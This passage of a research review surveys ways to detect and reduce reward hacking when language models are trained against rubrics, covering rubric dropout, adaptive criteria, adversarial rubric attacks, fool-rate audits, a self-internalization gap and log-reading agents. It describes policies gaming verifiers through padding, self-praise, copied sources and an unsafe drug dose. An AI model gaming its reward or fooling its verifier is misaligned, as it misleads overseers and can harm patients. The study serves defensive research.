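
variance of the lead = f × (1 − f) × sum of (lead on each criterion)²

Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other by 1 point on each of four criteria. When f, the share of criteria dropped, is 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy should therefore be slower to learn a trick that satisfies one criterion than to learn a broad improvement. The researchers offer this only as an intuition.

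The same formula applies to a single vital criterion. When the subset leaves out the bicarbonate dose, an answer that recommends 780 mEq loses no points for that dose at that step. The researchers suggest always including vital criteria, but they haven't tested this.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded each Qwen3 model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

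| Policy size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains are more convincing than the medical ones. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout, and the second run averaged 23.1, no better than training without dropout, so chance can produce a difference as large as the biggest medical gain. They recommend dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. In their medical tests on the largest policy, 50% did best and 60% did slightly worse than no dropout.

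Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The largest science policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points above the average late in the run with dropout. Dropout is most useful when nobody knows when to stop training, and it adds almost no computation because it needs no extra calls to the judge.

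Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or removes each group as a whole. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in six comparisons. The 2.8-point gain came from the one setting that the researchers ran twice, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout did better by 1.1 points. The grouping can also miss duplicates. In one rubric about a childhood elbow injury, it put two criteria that both required the peak age of 2 to 3 years in different groups.

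### Adding criteria during training

Dropout can't help with a fault that the rubric never mentions. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria during training. At each step, the policy and a comparison model each write eight answers to a question. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and writes weighted criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain, and they count towards the reward in the same step.

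Their mathematical argument assumes that the ideal reward is itself a weighted list of criteria:

error in the direction of training ≤ constant × total weight of the missing criteria

Adding criteria lowers this limit only if they belong on the ideal list, and a model that writes criteria can also write bad ones.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests with human-written rubrics, then tried several ways of adding to those rubrics. The table shows win rates on two benchmarks where a model judge compares answers. The middle column adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

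| Training rubric | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

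Comparing answers worked best, but its gain on AlpacaEval falls from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjusting for length. In a separate run on science and maths questions, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, a gain of about four of its 198 questions.

The last two rows help explain why the method works. If the policy has picked up a bad habit during training, comparing it with the original model should reveal the habit. Comparing it with the policy from one step earlier is less likely to, because that policy will have nearly the same habit. The two versions did about equally well, so much of the benefit may come from comparing varied answers rather than from catching new tricks. The experiment can't settle this because Rezaei and colleagues measured benchmark scores, not how often the policy hacked its reward.

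*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes research reports. Before training, a model writes criteria based on search results, and these apply throughout training. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers and the sources the policy found. It writes positive criteria for strengths that the rubric misses and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The system keeps only the added criteria that best separate the current answers.

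Training raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. This gain reflects the whole training method, which also rewarded searching and citing well, so it doesn't show how much the evolving criteria contributed. The final run took 27,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 580 for each of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, though web searches and long reports probably explain much of the difference.

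A weakness of the rule for keeping criteria is that the system discards the penalty for a fault when no current answer has that fault, because the penalty then doesn't distinguish between answers. If the fault appears later, GPT-4.1 must identify it again.

A broader objection is that adaptive rubrics can only react to behaviour that has already appeared. Rezaei and colleagues tell o3-mini not to add any criterion that isn't based on one of the two answers. If all 16 answers recommend 780 mEq, comparing them won't reveal the error. The objection is weaker for a new habit that appears in only some answers, since the system can penalise it before the policy learns from that batch. But a rare and dangerous fault may not appear in any of the sampled answers.

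### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, make this objection and propose looking for faults in advance. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric a model wrote from the question. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious fault. If a verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault, a repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

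For the bicarbonate question, the attacker might recommend 150 mEq over four hours, show the calculation, and say that the patient needs no further blood tests. The repair model could then add a criterion that requires follow-up tests.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics ranked 77.1% of pairs correctly, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0% for the best competing method, the refinement procedure from *Chasing the Tail*.

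Writing out the bad answers was important. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

The researchers also trained three small policies on 2,000 questions. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but some margins were small. On the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-3B scored 18.2 with directly written rubrics and 24.3 with RubricArmor, while Qwen3-4B scored 41.7 and 42.4 respectively. These higher benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of less hacking.

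RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls for each question, although the developer runs them only once. A more serious limit is that the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled every role except the verifier's. If it misclassifies 780 mEq as a safe first dose, it won't confirm an attack that recommends that dose. The attacks are also only guesses at what a policy will learn to do. Adding criteria during training responds to what the policy actually does, so a developer has good reason to combine the two methods.

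### Criteria that the verifier misapplies

A better rubric doesn't help if the verifier credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet. The most direct remedy is a better verifier, which greatly reduced undeserved credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The verifier may not need to be very large. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with their panel on 90.4% of medical criteria and 90.8% of science criteria, less than two points behind GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times larger. The researchers didn't train a policy with GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, so its mistakes might still be easy to exploit.

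Rubric authors can also write atomic criteria, each covering a single requirement, since the most common mistake was to accept half of a compound requirement. But splitting a criterion can build that partial credit into the rubric. If "recommends about 150 mEq" and "spreads the dose over four hours" become separate items, an answer that omits the time still earns points for the first, even from a perfect verifier. As with other prerequisites, software can withhold the points unless the answer meets both.

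A rubric can also penalise known tricks explicitly. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, Yun He and co-authors reported in 2025 that models fooled verifiers with long evaluations of their own answers, and proposed criteria against such behaviour. The same rule against self-praise or padding works for almost every question. But such rules only cover tricks that someone has already identified, and the model being trained may find subtler forms of them.

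The closest numerical evidence comes from Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, where adding fixed general criteria lowered the ordinary AlpacaEval score by 2.0 points but raised the length-adjusted score by 2.3. This is what one would expect if the answers contained less padding.

### Auditing a rubric as a measuring instrument

Some developers use one rubric for many questions, so a single loophole can affect all of them. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric and its judge together as a measuring instrument. Its audit checks whether the criteria are well formed, whether different judges give similar results, whether the scores match recorded preferences, and how easily an attacker can get a high score for a bad answer.

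For the last test, an attacker model reads a criterion and writes answers that should score well while violating its purpose. The researchers call the result the verified fool rate:

fool rate = attacks that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as violations ÷ all attacks

Each criterion was attacked 500 times. The fool rate ranged from 30% to 52% across rubrics from six methods, and agreement between judges did not predict it well. Two methods had nearly the same agreement (Krippendorff's alpha of .58 and .56) but fool rates of 33% and 52%. The rubrics with the lowest fool rate also had the lowest agreement, with an alpha of .32. Their low fool rate may be partly an artefact, because only 3% of their criteria applied to a typical question.

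Roy and colleagues also use the audit to repair rubrics. They show a model where a criterion failed, and the model may add a condition for when the criterion applies, cap the score, or replace a vague phrase with something observable. They accept an edit only if it lowers the fool rate without reducing agreement on a development set. This cut the fool rate of their own rubrics from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement on the main test fell from .531 to .519. When they ignored agreement, the fool rate fell further, to 29.9%, but agreement dropped to .488.

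These repairs barely changed how accurately the scores matched preferences. A different repair, which kept only criteria that preferred answers tended to meet, raised that accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. A rubric can therefore become harder to attack without becoming better at ranking ordinary answers, so developers need to test both.

When the verifying model flagged an attack as successful, a majority of three human annotators agreed with it 72.7% of the time, so large differences between fool rates are more reliable than the exact rates. Roy and colleagues didn't use the repaired rubrics to train a policy.

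### Comparing the policy with and without the rubric

No remedy yet reliably prevents hacking, so developers also need to know when to stop training. Having a panel of strong judges evaluate every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy found each token of those answers, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it:

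gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative because these answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, a gap of −0.3. A typical token is then about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. If training narrows the gap to −0.1, that rises to 90%, and the policy has become more likely to write the kind of answer it would write with the rubric when it sees only the question.

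This is useful only if the answers written with the rubric stay good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the runs with the weak verifier, where the panel's scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores for the policy's ordinary answers, at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two measures that mostly rise during training will correlate, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence of a link. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In the runs with the weak verifier, the training reward did not indicate when the panel's scores had peaked.

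The practical benefit was small in these experiments. Across three policy sizes, the checkpoint with the narrowest gap scored at most 0.13% below the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for the checkpoint chosen by training reward. Stopping at the right time would matter more in runs with a steeper decline, like the science runs in *Rubric Dropout*.

The gap also can't show whether a rubric is bad. In the medical run with the strong verifier, it kept narrowing until the end of training, although judges who didn't see the rubric mostly preferred the original model. The policy was getting closer to satisfying a rubric that rewarded the wrong things. If a rubric rewarded the dangerous dose of 780 mEq, a narrowing gap would mean that the policy was learning that dose.

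### Reading the training logs

A developer can also search the training logs for signs of hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests an AI agent that does this with logs from CHERRL, the set-up with planted biases. The agent sees the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not which part of a score came from the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

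The best version found the hacking in all six runs where it occurred and dated its onset to within 20 steps on average. Most of the dating error came from the three-part format, whose onset is hard to date by any method. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, found it in all six with each of three Claude models but dated its onset less accurately.

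These conditions were favourable because each run had only one planted bias, and the resulting habit was easy to describe once someone had noticed it. Hacking occurred in all six runs, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about healthy training. The agent doesn't fix anything, but researchers could turn its description of a habit into a new criterion and use the original model's answers to check that the criterion doesn't penalise good work.

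### Tests against human judgment

Language models graded the policies in all of these training experiments, except on tests with fixed answers. People contributed less directly. Doctors wrote the criteria for the medical benchmark in *Rubric Dropout*, and Rezaei and colleagues used human marks to choose their verifier. Experts checked Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on a separate set of answers, and people supplied most of the preferences in Roy and colleagues' audit. But none of these experiments had people compare answers from policies trained with and without a remedy. The remedies have therefore improved scores from other models, which may share some of the verifier's mistakes.

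Periodic checks by judges who don't see the rubric are the cheapest way to look for faults the rubric doesn't cover. There should be several of these judges, from a different company than the verifier. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges gave almost opposite verdicts on the same science answers. When judges disagree that much, a developer needs experts to settle the matter.

An expert check doesn't need to be very large. If doctors compared 100 pairs of answers from the original and trained models, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a preference as strong as the 78.4% in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. Detecting a 55–45 split would take about 400 pairs. The doctors shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and they should judge whether each answer would lead to safe treatment before they see any criteria. Each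 check also needs new questions, because a developer who keeps picking the model that does best on the same 100 questions will eventually overfit to those too.
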